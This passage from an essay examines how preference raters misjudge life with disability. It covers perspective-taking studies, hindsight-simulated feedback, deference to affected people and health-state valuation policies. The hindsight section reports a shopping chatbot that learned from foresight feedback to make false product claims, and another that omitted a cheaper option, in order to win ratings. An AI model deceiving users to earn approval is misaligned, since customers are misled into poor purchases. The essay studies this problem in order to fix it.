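A 25th experiment compared imagining another person's perspective with asking that person questions. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent that time asking their partner about either half or all of the statements. They heard spoken answers but still had to guess the ratings.

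| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined and wrote about the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The fall from 4.9 to 4.0 could be due to chance, but those who imagined their partner's day also made larger errors on average, and that difference was statistically significant. Predictors in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done, so a developer can't use raters' confidence to tell which of them understand the user.

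Simulating a disability, for example by wearing a blindfold, can make outsiders' judgements worse. *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015) found that such simulations lowered people's opinion of what disabled people can do, because they highlight the first difficulties of becoming disabled. An hour in a wheelchair would teach a rater little about living with a disability long term.

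*Through a looking glass darkly*, a review by two of the researchers who ran the 25 experiments, likewise concludes that taking another's perspective improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances. It finds that the most widely effective method is to get the other person's own account. A study by Schroeder and Epley, described by the Happier Lives Institute, gives an example of a mistake that asking would have prevented. Charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate the importance of psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.81 out of 10 and physical needs, such as food, at 8.84. Homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

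Raters usually can't question the person who wrote a prompt. When users agree to share their prompts, a developer could ask them a few fixed questions, such as what matters most to them in the decision, and show the rater their answers. But the couples in the experiment were reporting opinions they already held, while the paralysed woman can only guess how she will feel in five years.

### Reports from people who have lived the outcome

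People who have been paralysed for longer are the best informants about the later years. The best-known experiment on using others' reports, in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009), was about a much smaller event. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a few minutes' speed date with a man. Those who saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him predicted more accurately than those who saw his photograph and profile, yet most participants thought the profile would be the better guide.

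One stranger's rating worked well because the women came from the same community and met the same man in the same setting. Two people with spinal injuries may differ in pain, money and family support, so one person's report is a much weaker guide to another's life. A developer would need to collect many reports and show how much they vary.

Some of the trials that Brazier and colleagues describe used information from patients in this way. Clarke and colleagues showed the public multimedia presentations with information from people living with Gaucher disease, a rare inherited illness. Cunningham and Hunt used photographs of patients alongside written descriptions of facial and dental deformities. In both studies, the public's values did not differ significantly from patients' values. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a small study can fail to detect a real difference, and the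 public's values might have been similar without the extra material.

*Sick but satisfied* tested the effect of adding a person's level of satisfaction to the description of an illness. Participants chose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in full health. When the description included high satisfaction with health or life, they were more likely to choose the longer life with the illness. Low satisfaction with health made them more likely to choose the shorter, healthy life, except when the description already included extreme pain. The researchers suggest that participants already assumed anyone in extreme pain would be dissatisfied. The participants' own life satisfaction generally made no difference.

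This is similar to the choice about the operation, and it shows that one line about how people feel can change which option an outsider prefers. But the satisfaction levels were part of invented scenarios. Participants accepted both high and low levels, so raters might accept a misleading report just as readily.

A card next to the two answers could show raters the reports. The card should give the share of people who were doing badly as well as the average, along with where the people lived and how long they had had the condition. A few personal accounts could explain the figures, as long as the developer doesn't choose only inspiring ones.

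### Rating after the outcome is known

Raters would not need to predict if they gave their feedback after the outcome. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in their simulated shopping experiment. A language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens next, and the rater sees the result before choosing between two responses.

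They distinguish two ways of valuing a response. In simplified form:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, and *U*(*s*) is how much the person benefits in that state, given what she decides to do. In the foresight value, *b*(*s*) is the probability the rater assigns to the state after reading the response. In the hindsight value, *p*(*s*) comes from a simulator that doesn't need the response as an input.

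Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest one has it. If a suitable purchase counts as 1 and an unsuitable one as −1, a customer who is 90 per cent sure that the claim is true gives the purchase a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A simulator working from the product data gives it a hindsight value of −1. A persuasive answer can raise the customer's confidence but not the chance that the purchase is suitable, so training on hindsight does not reward false promises.

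The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot had a table with the prices and eight features of three options, and the customer had one essential requirement. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For instance, with suitable televisions at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. Liang and colleagues call this score true utility.

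The labels came from Llama-3.1-70B, a large open language model, rather than from people. The model played the customer, made the decision and chose the better of two conversations, producing 11,000 preference pairs for each task. To check the simulated customer, the researchers gave 10 of the shopping scenarios to 30 people each. The model's preference matched the majority's in all 10, and its actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This check was narrow, and it doesn't indicate how well a simulated rater would stand in for people on questions about illness.

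When a small shopping chatbot learned from feedback given before the outcome, its average true utility fell to −0.71. With feedback given after a simulated outcome, it reached 0.18. Restaurant and course recommendations followed the same pattern. When the chatbot's own, much weaker model replaced the large simulator, the shopping chatbot's utility still reached 0.12. A somewhat inaccurate simulator can therefore still be useful, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot claims.

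Next, 200 people tried shopping chatbots trained in the two ways. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again.

| | Trained on feedback before the outcome | Trained on feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
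| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would not have noticed that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The researchers had given the participants requirements to act out, but the outcomes differed greatly.

In one of the failures, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The simulated outcome covered only what the customer bought, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for leaving out the cheaper one. Similarly, a woman who survived the operation and walked again might rate the advice highly even if it never mentioned that many people live well with paralysis. Raters would need to see outcomes for both options.

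A serious medical decision also plays out over decades. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches the ideal as raters see further ahead. If they see *N* steps, the benefits they don't see can change the comparison between two responses by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where *γ* is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. Suppose each step is a year, the yearly benefit lies between 0 and 1, and *γ* is 0.9. The most that anyone could gain over an unlimited time is then 10. After five years, up to 5.3 of that is still out of sight, and after 20 years, up to 1.1. A buyer knows almost at once whether a television has the right resolution.

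The proof also assumes that raters judge the outcomes they see correctly, apart from random error. That is reasonable for a missing feature on a television, but outsiders misjudge life with a disability. Suppose the simulator shows that five years later the woman uses a wheelchair, has gone back to writing software and sees her friends at weekends. The rater now knows what happened, but he still has to judge how her life feels to her, and he may think it sadder than she does.

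The simulator could add the woman's own rating of her life, but a language model would have to invent it. Since such models have overestimated how much poor health lowers life satisfaction, the simulated woman might be unhappier than a real one. If so, her rating would seem to confirm the rater's mistake. In the formula, *p* would be wrong in the same direction as *b*, and training on hindsight would repeat the error.

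Reports from real people avoid this problem, but a developer would have to wait five years to learn how patients felt five years after a decision. By then, some patients would have died or lost touch. In the invented example, 75 of every 100 people who have the operation return to full health and 25 die. If the follow-up included only people who could reply, the operation would score 1.0 and living with the condition 0.80. Counting each death as 0 lowers the operation's score to 0.75 and reverses the ranking. Missing replies from unhappy survivors are harder to correct for, because nobody knows what they would have written.

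A developer could save time by showing raters existing studies that followed patients for years. These studies provide evidence about people who faced a similar choice, but not about what happened to the people who received either of the two answers.

### One task with new instructions

An ordinary instruction for the woman's question might be "Read both responses and choose the one you would rather receive." The version below combines the four remedies.

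| Instruction to the rater | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| 1. Of 100 people with this injury, how many do you think would call their quality of life average or better after five years? Write down a number before you go on. | Untested for AI training. It records the rater's belief so that the developer can compare it with real reports. |
| 2. Think of a serious setback at least a year ago. Write two sentences on how your feelings about it changed. | Untested for AI training. Adaptation exercises have raised the public's values for paraplegia. The developer should omit this step for severe depression. |
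| 3. Read what the woman has told us about her priorities. If she hasn't mentioned something, don't assume that she shares your view. | Untested for AI training. Asking worked better than imagining when people predicted a partner's opinions. |
| 4. Read the card on life with this injury. It gives the share of people who are doing well and badly, where they live, and how long ago they were injured. | Untested for AI training. Information about patients' satisfaction has changed the public's choices between health scenarios. |
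| 5. Read what happened to people who had the operation and to people who did not. The figures include deaths and people who lost touch. | Simulated outcomes improved AI training for shopping, restaurants and courses. Real follow-up and medical decisions are untested. |
| 6. Choose the response that would help this woman more. Then mark what decided it: the facts about life with the injury, her priorities, or the writing. | Untested for AI training. The second answer may help to separate mistaken beliefs from differences in values. |

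Nobody has tested the steps together either. If the labels changed, a developer couldn't tell which step was responsible without giving different steps to different raters. The card and the follow-up figures are probably the most useful because they add information, while in the writing exercise raters only use what they already know. But raters who have just read a card may prefer whichever answer repeats its figures, and the reward model could learn to favour statistics about disability even when the user has asked about something else.

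A rater who follows every step may still lack the most important fact, which is how much risk of death the woman would accept for a chance to walk. If she hasn't said, he can't find it on the card or in the follow-up figures, and has to use the risk he would accept himself.

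## Letting affected people decide

A developer could ask insiders instead of trying to improve outsiders' predictions. Deference means letting insiders' judgements decide a defined question, such as how people with paralysis feel five years after their injury. In weaker arrangements, insiders influence the labels but don't settle them.

### From advice to authority

The weakest arrangement is to consult insiders on the instructions to raters. For example, sighted annotators built a preference dataset by following guidelines drawn from blind users. This arrangement needs few insiders, because a dozen can influence every label. But the developer can ignore their advice, and outsiders still decide any case that the guidelines don't cover.

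A developer could also send prompts about paralysis to raters who live with it, but a person or program first has to recognise those prompts. That is easy for the question about the operation, but hard when a woman asks for holiday ideas without mentioning her wheelchair. Sending prompts to insiders also achieves little if their labels are then pooled with everyone else's. In the invented example of the operation, insiders who supplied 5 per cent of the labels hardly changed the reward model's scores.

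The developer could therefore count insiders' labels more heavily. For that 5 per cent to reverse the reward model's preference, each insider's label would have to count as much as about 36 outsiders' labels. In a batch of 100 labels, five people would hold about two thirds of the total weight, and one insider's careless label would count as much as about 36 careful labels from outsiders.

Under full deference, the developer treats insiders' labels as correct, as Suvarna and colleagues did when they tested their toxicity classifiers. Outsiders could still do most of the labelling. Insiders could label a few hundred prompts, and the developer could let outsiders whose answers closely matched theirs label the rest. This check would remove the outsiders who understood the condition least, whereas checking raters against the majority might remove the insiders.

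### Predicting what insiders would choose

A few insiders can't label every prompt, so some researchers train a model to predict what they would have chosen. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, the jury learning of Gordon and colleagues (2022), which predicts how each annotator would judge a post. The operator picks the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, and receives the jury's predicted verdict and the spread of opinion within it. Fleisig and colleagues point out that the operator may not recognise which group a post is about, or may pick jurors who are likely to agree with the operator.

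Their own system makes that choice automatically. One language model identifies the groups a post might harm. A second predicts how offensive each annotator would find the post, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), using the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about life online, such as whether toxic posts had ever targeted them. The system then takes the predicted ratings of the annotators who belong to the groups the first model identified.

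When the second model was given only the text of a post, its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.88 points. Adding either the annotators' demographic details or their survey answers reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. The system also predicted the average rating of the targeted group's members 22 per cent better than a model that did not use information about the annotators. But a model can learn a group's opinions this way only if enough members of the group have labelled something, and the information about the annotators did not include disability.

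Newer reward models apply a similar idea to AI answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes learning features that all raters share and separate weights for each person, so that a few labels can adapt the model to a new person. In principle, a developer could ask 50 paralysed people for a few labels each and predict how they would rate other answers. That would be better founded than telling a model to answer as a paralysed person, since such prompts mostly failed in Elle's tests of reward models.

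Predicting insiders' labels extends their influence to prompts that none of them has read, but they can't object to the labels predicted for them. A developer would need to keep some of the insiders' labels out of training and use them to check the predictions, especially on prompts unlike those used in training.

### When four people are better than two hundred

Deference usually means relying on fewer people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the outsiders' shared error is. Suppose raters estimate how people with an injury rate their own lives, and the developer averages the estimates. If the raters' random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

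$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where *b* is the error that all the raters share, *σ* is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and *n* is the number of raters. More raters reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and outsiders share an error of 0.5, the average of 200 outsiders' ratings has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 0.005 = 0.255. The average of four insiders' ratings, with no shared error, has a slightly lower one of 1/4 = 0.25. Even a million outsiders would only bring their figure down to about 0.25, the same as the four insiders'.

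Insiders may also share an error, for example because they are in denial or because the unhappiest people refuse to take part. The table shows how many insiders are needed to do at least as well as 200 outsiders.

| Insiders' shared error | If outsiders' shared error is 0.5 | If outsiders' shared error is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 11 | No number is enough |
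| 0.6 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

A small group of insiders can compete with a large group of outsiders only if the insiders' shared error is smaller. The right-hand column may be realistic for some illnesses, since it matches the average gap Peeters and Stiggelbout found between patients' values and other people's, though the gap was much wider when patients valued their own health. Four insiders from the same support group would be worth only about three independent ones if their random errors had a correlation of 0.1.

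Four insiders may do better than 200 outsiders, but combining the two groups does better still. If the developer averages each group separately and gives the two averages equal weight, the expected squared error falls to about 0.126, half that of either group alone. The large number of outsiders reduces random error, and including the insiders halves the outsiders' shared error. With 50 unbiased insiders, however, the insiders' average alone has an expected squared error of 0.02, and mixing it equally with the outsiders' average raises this to 0.069. Combining the groups therefore makes sense for conditions where a developer can find only a handful of insiders, but relying on insiders alone is better where it can find dozens.

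All of this assumes there is a true answer to estimate. How people with an injury rate their lives on average does have a true answer, but the formula can't determine how much risk of death is worth taking to walk again.

### How health services chose

Health services had to decide whose judgements to use before AI developers did, and most chose the public's. According to Brazier and colleagues, agencies in Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom preferred the public's values in 2017, although those in Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted people's valuations of their own health.

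One reason to use the public's values rather than patients' is that the public pays for the service. An American expert panel also argued in 1996 that people should set priorities as if they did not know which illnesses they would have, so that nobody could favour their own. Values from one sample of the public are also comparable with each other. Patients tend to compare themselves with others who have the same illness, so a value of 0.7 from people with arthritis may not mean the same as 0.7 from people with cancer. *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* (Hartog, Willems and colleagues, 2019) gives democratic legitimacy as the reason most national guidelines require the public's values.

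Finding people in every state of health to ask would also be hard. The EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire, rates mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression on five levels each, which makes 3,125 possible combinations. Brazier and colleagues estimate that more than nine in ten of these each occur in no more than 0.02 per cent of the population. To find 200 people in one such state, researchers would have to screen about a million.

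Patients still have a part in this system. In a typical trial, they report their own health on the questionnaire, and researchers use the public's values to turn their answers into a number that represents how bad their condition is.

### New values in the United Kingdom

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) again bases Britain's values for states of health on the judgments of the general public. Researchers interviewed 1,200 adults chosen to represent the population, each of whom valued ten states in time trade-offs. The interviews covered 102 states, and a statistical model estimated the values of the rest. The worst possible state received a value of −0.567, which means that the public considers it worse than being dead. Anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities lower the values more than they did in the previous set, from the 1990s. For anxiety and depression,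 this brings the public's values closer to the reports of people who have had them.

The main user is NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund and requires valuation studies to reflect the general population. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the drug industry's trade association, that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values.

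Disabled people could lose from the change, even though it assigns a higher value to their lives. Nevega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, found that health-state values rise under the new set, most of all for severe conditions. As in the invented example of the charity, higher values make medicines that extend life in poor health look more cost-effective, and medicines that improve health without extending life look less so.

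NICE judges medicines by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life multiplied by its health-state value. NICE reports that, in an analysis of past decisions, this cost rose by an average of 59 per cent for medicines that do not affect how long people live. If a medicine's total cost stays the same, a rise of that size means its measured benefit has fallen by about 37 per cent. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out.

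Deferring to affected people could have the same result if it replaced the public's values with higher ones. This is a reason to be careful about using anyone's ratings of how a life feels to decide who receives money.

### Sweden and the United States

Sweden is the usual example of a country that relies on patients' own valuations of their health. Its 2003 advice on economic evaluations was to prefer values from "persons in the health condition in question" to the public's estimates. Researchers later asked tens of thousands of Swedes to value their own health, which made it possible to convert questionnaire answers into values based on experience. Most of these people were in good health, so the values for severe conditions rest on few answers.

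The current rules are less definite. Since 1 October 2026, TLV, the agency that decides which medicines the Swedish state subsidises, has applied new guidelines, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel*. They require quality-of-life figures to start from patients' reports of their own health. Patients may fill in a standard questionnaire or value their health directly. If they use a questionnaire, the applicant must state which set of values was used to convert the answers, but that set doesn't have to come from people with experience of ill health. The consultation document, *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), proposed repealing the 2003 advice and described its criteria for economic evaluation as ones TLV already applied, so the practice may have changed less than the wording.

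United States law limits how quality-of-life values can be used in health care, whoever supplied them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, from deciding coverage with a cost per quality-adjusted life year that discounts a life because of disability. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 sets a similar rule for Medicare's drug price negotiations. A 2024 regulation from the federal health department bars organisations that receive its funds from denying or limiting care by using a measure that gives extra years of life a lower value because the person is disabled. The department can rewrite this regulation without an act of Congress, which repealing either law would require.

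A charity that adopted the same principle would prefer ten more years with paralysis to seven and a half in full health, whether it used insiders' or outsiders' values. The principle protects disabled people from outsiders' pessimism without anyone having to measure it. But the principle applies only to extending lives, so it doesn't help the woman deciding about her own operation.

### Objections to deference

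Insiders disagree with one another, and an average can hide their disagreement. For example, a single figure for people with locked-in syndrome would describe neither the happy majority nor the very unhappy minority. But outsiders disagree too, so disagreement among insiders is no reason to prefer outsiders' labels. On a question of fact, a user also needs to know how insiders' answers vary. A developer could keep the individual labels and train the system to mention both kinds of experience. Fleisig and colleagues' system predicted the amount of disagreement among annotators 33 per cent better than a model that ignored who they were, so a similar system might identify prompts on which insiders would disagree.

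It can also be hard to tell who is an insider, and a paid rater might invent a condition to qualify for better work. Asking for medical records would discourage fraud but also drive away honest people who value their privacy. A developer could instead ask about experience, such as whether a rater has used a wheelchair every day for at least a year. In Fleisig and colleagues' study, questions about experience online were as useful as demographic ones for predicting individual ratings, which suggests that developers may not always need to ask about identity. Developers would need different questions for illness, and a determined liar could still answer them falsely.

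People who have just become disabled may disagree with those who have had years to adapt. A rater injured two months ago is the better judge of whether an answer would be bearable to read so soon after the injury. A rater injured ten years ago may have partly forgotten that time, but knows more about the life that may follow. The developer should record how long each rater has had the condition and use this to decide which questions to give them. The people who fared worst may be missing from the long-term group because they have died or are too ill to work as raters.

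Rating answers may itself harm the raters. To compare the two answers about the operation, a paralysed rater has to consider whether a life like his own is worth risking death to escape, and a developer might want hundreds of such comparisons from him. Brazier and colleagues raise a similar concern about asking people with incurable conditions to imagine a return to full health at the cost of a shorter life. The rarer a condition is, the more labels each person with it would have to supply. Developers should pay raters for their expertise as well as their time, and let them skip any prompt. Before asking for new labels, developers could also use existing studies of patients, since people who report their own mood provide evidence without having to read about a stranger's crisis.

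The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises deference in the essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and the book *Elite Capture* (2022). He argues that people who want to defer to a group usually defer to whichever members are already present, who often differ from the rest in the education, money or connections that brought them there. He also denies that suffering makes people wise, and warns that deference can let powerful people avoid responsibility by saying they only did what the affected people wanted. He would rather people build institutions together and judge those institutions by what they achieve.

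The first argument applies directly to preference raters. Paralysed people who label text online have a computer, some education and enough energy to work, so they may have little in common with the mostly unemployed patients in the Ugandan study. Recruiting through hospitals and care homes in several countries would help, but it would cost far more than advertising on a freelancing website.

The argument about wisdom is weaker when the question is narrow. Insiders don't need to be wise to report that they are in a good mood, because they have access to their own feelings. It is much less safe to assume that a paralysed rater knows what an AI system should tell every paralysed person. A developer that defers to insiders also remains responsible for choosing them, the question and the weight given to their answers, and it should have to defend those choices if the resulting advice does harm.

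### People who can't report for themselves

Deference is hardest to apply to people who can't describe their own lives. Dementia, which affects memory, insight and communication, is the most common example. In *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, Rowen, Mulhern and colleagues (2015) asked 71 people with mild dementia, 71 carers and 155 members of the public to value eight written descriptions of life with dementia, using time trade-offs. The descriptions covered matters such as cheerfulness or liveliness, worry about forgetting things, frustration and loneliness.

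Patients and carers both gave lower values than the public, the reverse of the usual gap. The difference averaged 0.21 for patients and 0.18 for carers. On the worst description in the carers' set, the public's average was 0.37 and the carers' was 0.05. Patients and carers valued different sets of descriptions, so the study can't show which group was more negative.

The public participants may not have realized they were valuing life with dementia, because the researchers didn't tell them that the survey was about it. Patients gave a value of 0.82, compared with the public's 0.96, to a description of someone who is often cheerful and has none of the listed problems. That gap of 0.14 is about two thirds of the average gap, and problems in the description can't explain it. The patients may have pictured the rest of the illness, or been more willing to give up years of life. They were 78 years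 old on average, and the public sample was 50. Rowen and colleagues adjusted for age and other characteristics and found that these made little difference, but the two groups had so few people of similar ages that the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of age from that of dementia.

The patients rated their own current health almost as highly as the public did, with average scores of 0.85 and 0.87 on a standard questionnaire. They seem to have thought their own lives were reasonably good and the described lives much worse. The questionnaire may also miss the effects of dementia. Rowen and colleagues cite a study in which 48 per cent of people with dementia reported no problems on it.

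Even mild dementia made the interviews difficult. Of the 90 patients who began, 19 stopped before the end because of tiredness, misunderstanding or distress, compared with two of 73 carers. For 13 per cent of the patients who finished, interviewers doubted that the patient had understood the task, though excluding these patients hardly changed the results. The interviews did not include people with severe dementia, who most often need someone else to decide for them.

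Carers are the obvious substitute for the patient, but they are outsiders too. They see her every day and can report whether she smiles at visitors or struggles when a nurse washes her. They may also be exhausted or grieving, and their view of her life may reflect what the illness has done to their own. A developer who uses carers as raters should therefore ask separately what they have observed and how they think she feels, and shouldn't record either answer as a patient's. People with mild dementia can describe some of the experience, but they too can only predict what the later stages are like.

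If a son asks a chatbot whether to move his mother into a care home and she can no longer decide for herself, the best guide may be what she said when she could, together with what he and the staff notice now. These can conflict if, for example, she dreaded care homes but seems content on a trial stay. Labels from carers or patients can't settle whether her earlier wishes or her present contentment should count for more, because that is a question about values.

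### Dividing the questions

A developer could divide authority instead of giving it all to one group. People with a condition would settle questions about how it feels, a wider public would settle trade-offs between groups, and each user's stated wishes would govern the advice that user receives. Health systems already do something similar. Patients report their health, the public's values help to set budgets, and a patient can refuse a treatment even if it is cost-effective. Hartog and colleagues also apply different ethical principles to decisions about one patient and decisions about policy.

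The division prevents a high rating from being used against the people who gave it. Hartog and colleagues describe the philosopher Norman Daniels's theory of justice, which holds that health care should protect people's opportunities to take part in society. On this view, a disabled person who is satisfied with life can still claim support for the opportunities she has lost. Disabled people's reports that they are happy would then correct an AI system's overly negative predictions without weakening anyone's claim to a wheelchair or a ramp.

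Insiders' ratings need careful interpretation even when they describe how a condition feels. Hartog and colleagues imagine two cancer treatments that lead to equally long survival, one of which is harsher and leaves patients in slightly worse health. Its side effects lower those patients' standards, so they report a better quality of life than patients who had the milder treatment. A new patient who sees only the scores may choose the harsher treatment and regret it. Insiders' reports are therefore safer for describing life with a condition than for ranking treatments, unless researchers have also checked whether the meaning of the ratings has changed.

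If the public decides the trade-offs, the people deciding will include the same outsiders whose forecasts are in doubt. Brazier and colleagues favour showing people what patients report before asking for their values. One method is a citizens' jury, a small group that hears evidence from experts, discusses it and makes a recommendation. Members could do a time trade-off before and after the discussion so researchers could see what it changed. In 2017 Brazier and colleagues knew of no jury that had valued states of health. An informed majority could still be unfair to a minority, and laws like the American ones set limits that a vote can't override.

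Most requests to a chatbot involve no trade-off between groups, so the user's own wishes would usually matter most. Current training may not make systems follow them closely enough. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) asked four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to recommend treatment for two patients, one with cancer and one with chest discomfort. Basu added one statement of the patient's wishes at a time, such as a preference for quality over length of life, and asked each model to rate on a five-point scale how aggressive its recommendation was.

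The models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, but on average their ratings moved by only 13 to 27 per cent of the greatest possible change, depending on the model. Where a wish clearly pointed towards more or less aggressive treatment, the ratings moved that way 63 to 100 per cent of the time. A small change isn't always wrong, since the medical facts may strongly favour one treatment. The study is a pilot with two cases, and the models rated their own answers, but it shows why a rater shouldn't credit an answer just for mentioning what the user wants.

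A developer can test for this without knowing how good any life is. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models whether an imaginary household should vote for a cleaner-rivers policy at different levels of tax. Sensible advice should become less favorable as the tax rises. Two older models almost always recommended voting for the policy, even at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000, while the two newest changed their advice as the tax rose. Advice that stays the same whatever the tax can't be right for every household, though passing this test doesn't show that a model's advice is good.

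The same test would work for the operation, which has a 25 per cent chance of killing the woman. Two prompts could be identical except for the highest risk of death she says she would accept. If her limit is 10 per cent, the answer should advise her to refuse surgery, and if it is 40 per cent, the answer should favour surgery. Raters could label such pairs without imagining paralysis, because they would only have to check whether the advice fits her limit.

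Her limit may rest on a mistaken forecast, since she has been paralysed for only two months. Hartog and colleagues give the example of an anxious heart patient who notices every twinge, fears the worst and insists on a procedure he doesn't need. A system that followed stated wishes without question would fail both of them. Under the divided arrangement, the system would first tell the woman what people with her injury report after several years, including those who are doing badly, and then ask whether she still wants to take the risk. If she does, neither the raters' preferences nor those of other paralysed people would be a reason to steer her away from it.
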